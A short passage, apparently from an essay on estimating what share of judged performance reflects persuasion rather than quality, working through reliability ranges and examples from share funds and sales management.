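The ranges for reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 don't overlap, so the conversion can distinguish very predictable domains from very unpredictable ones if its other assumptions hold. It can't reliably rank domains that are closer in predictability.

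Even the wide gap disappears if the noise in impressions is unknown. Suppose that in the unpredictable domain its variance could be as high as four times the variance of quality, or that in the predictable domain it could be as low as a quarter of it. The range is then 25% to 89% for a reliability of 0.2 and 10% to 67% for a reliability of 0.8.

For share funds, the data allow a persuasion share anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. Marketing budgets suggest about 40% to 50%, while the conversion gives 64% for a five-year record if skill varies by 2% and nearly 100% if rankings don't repeat at all. For sales, the basic estimate is 15% if the manager judges a year of results and more than 50% if the manager judges a week.
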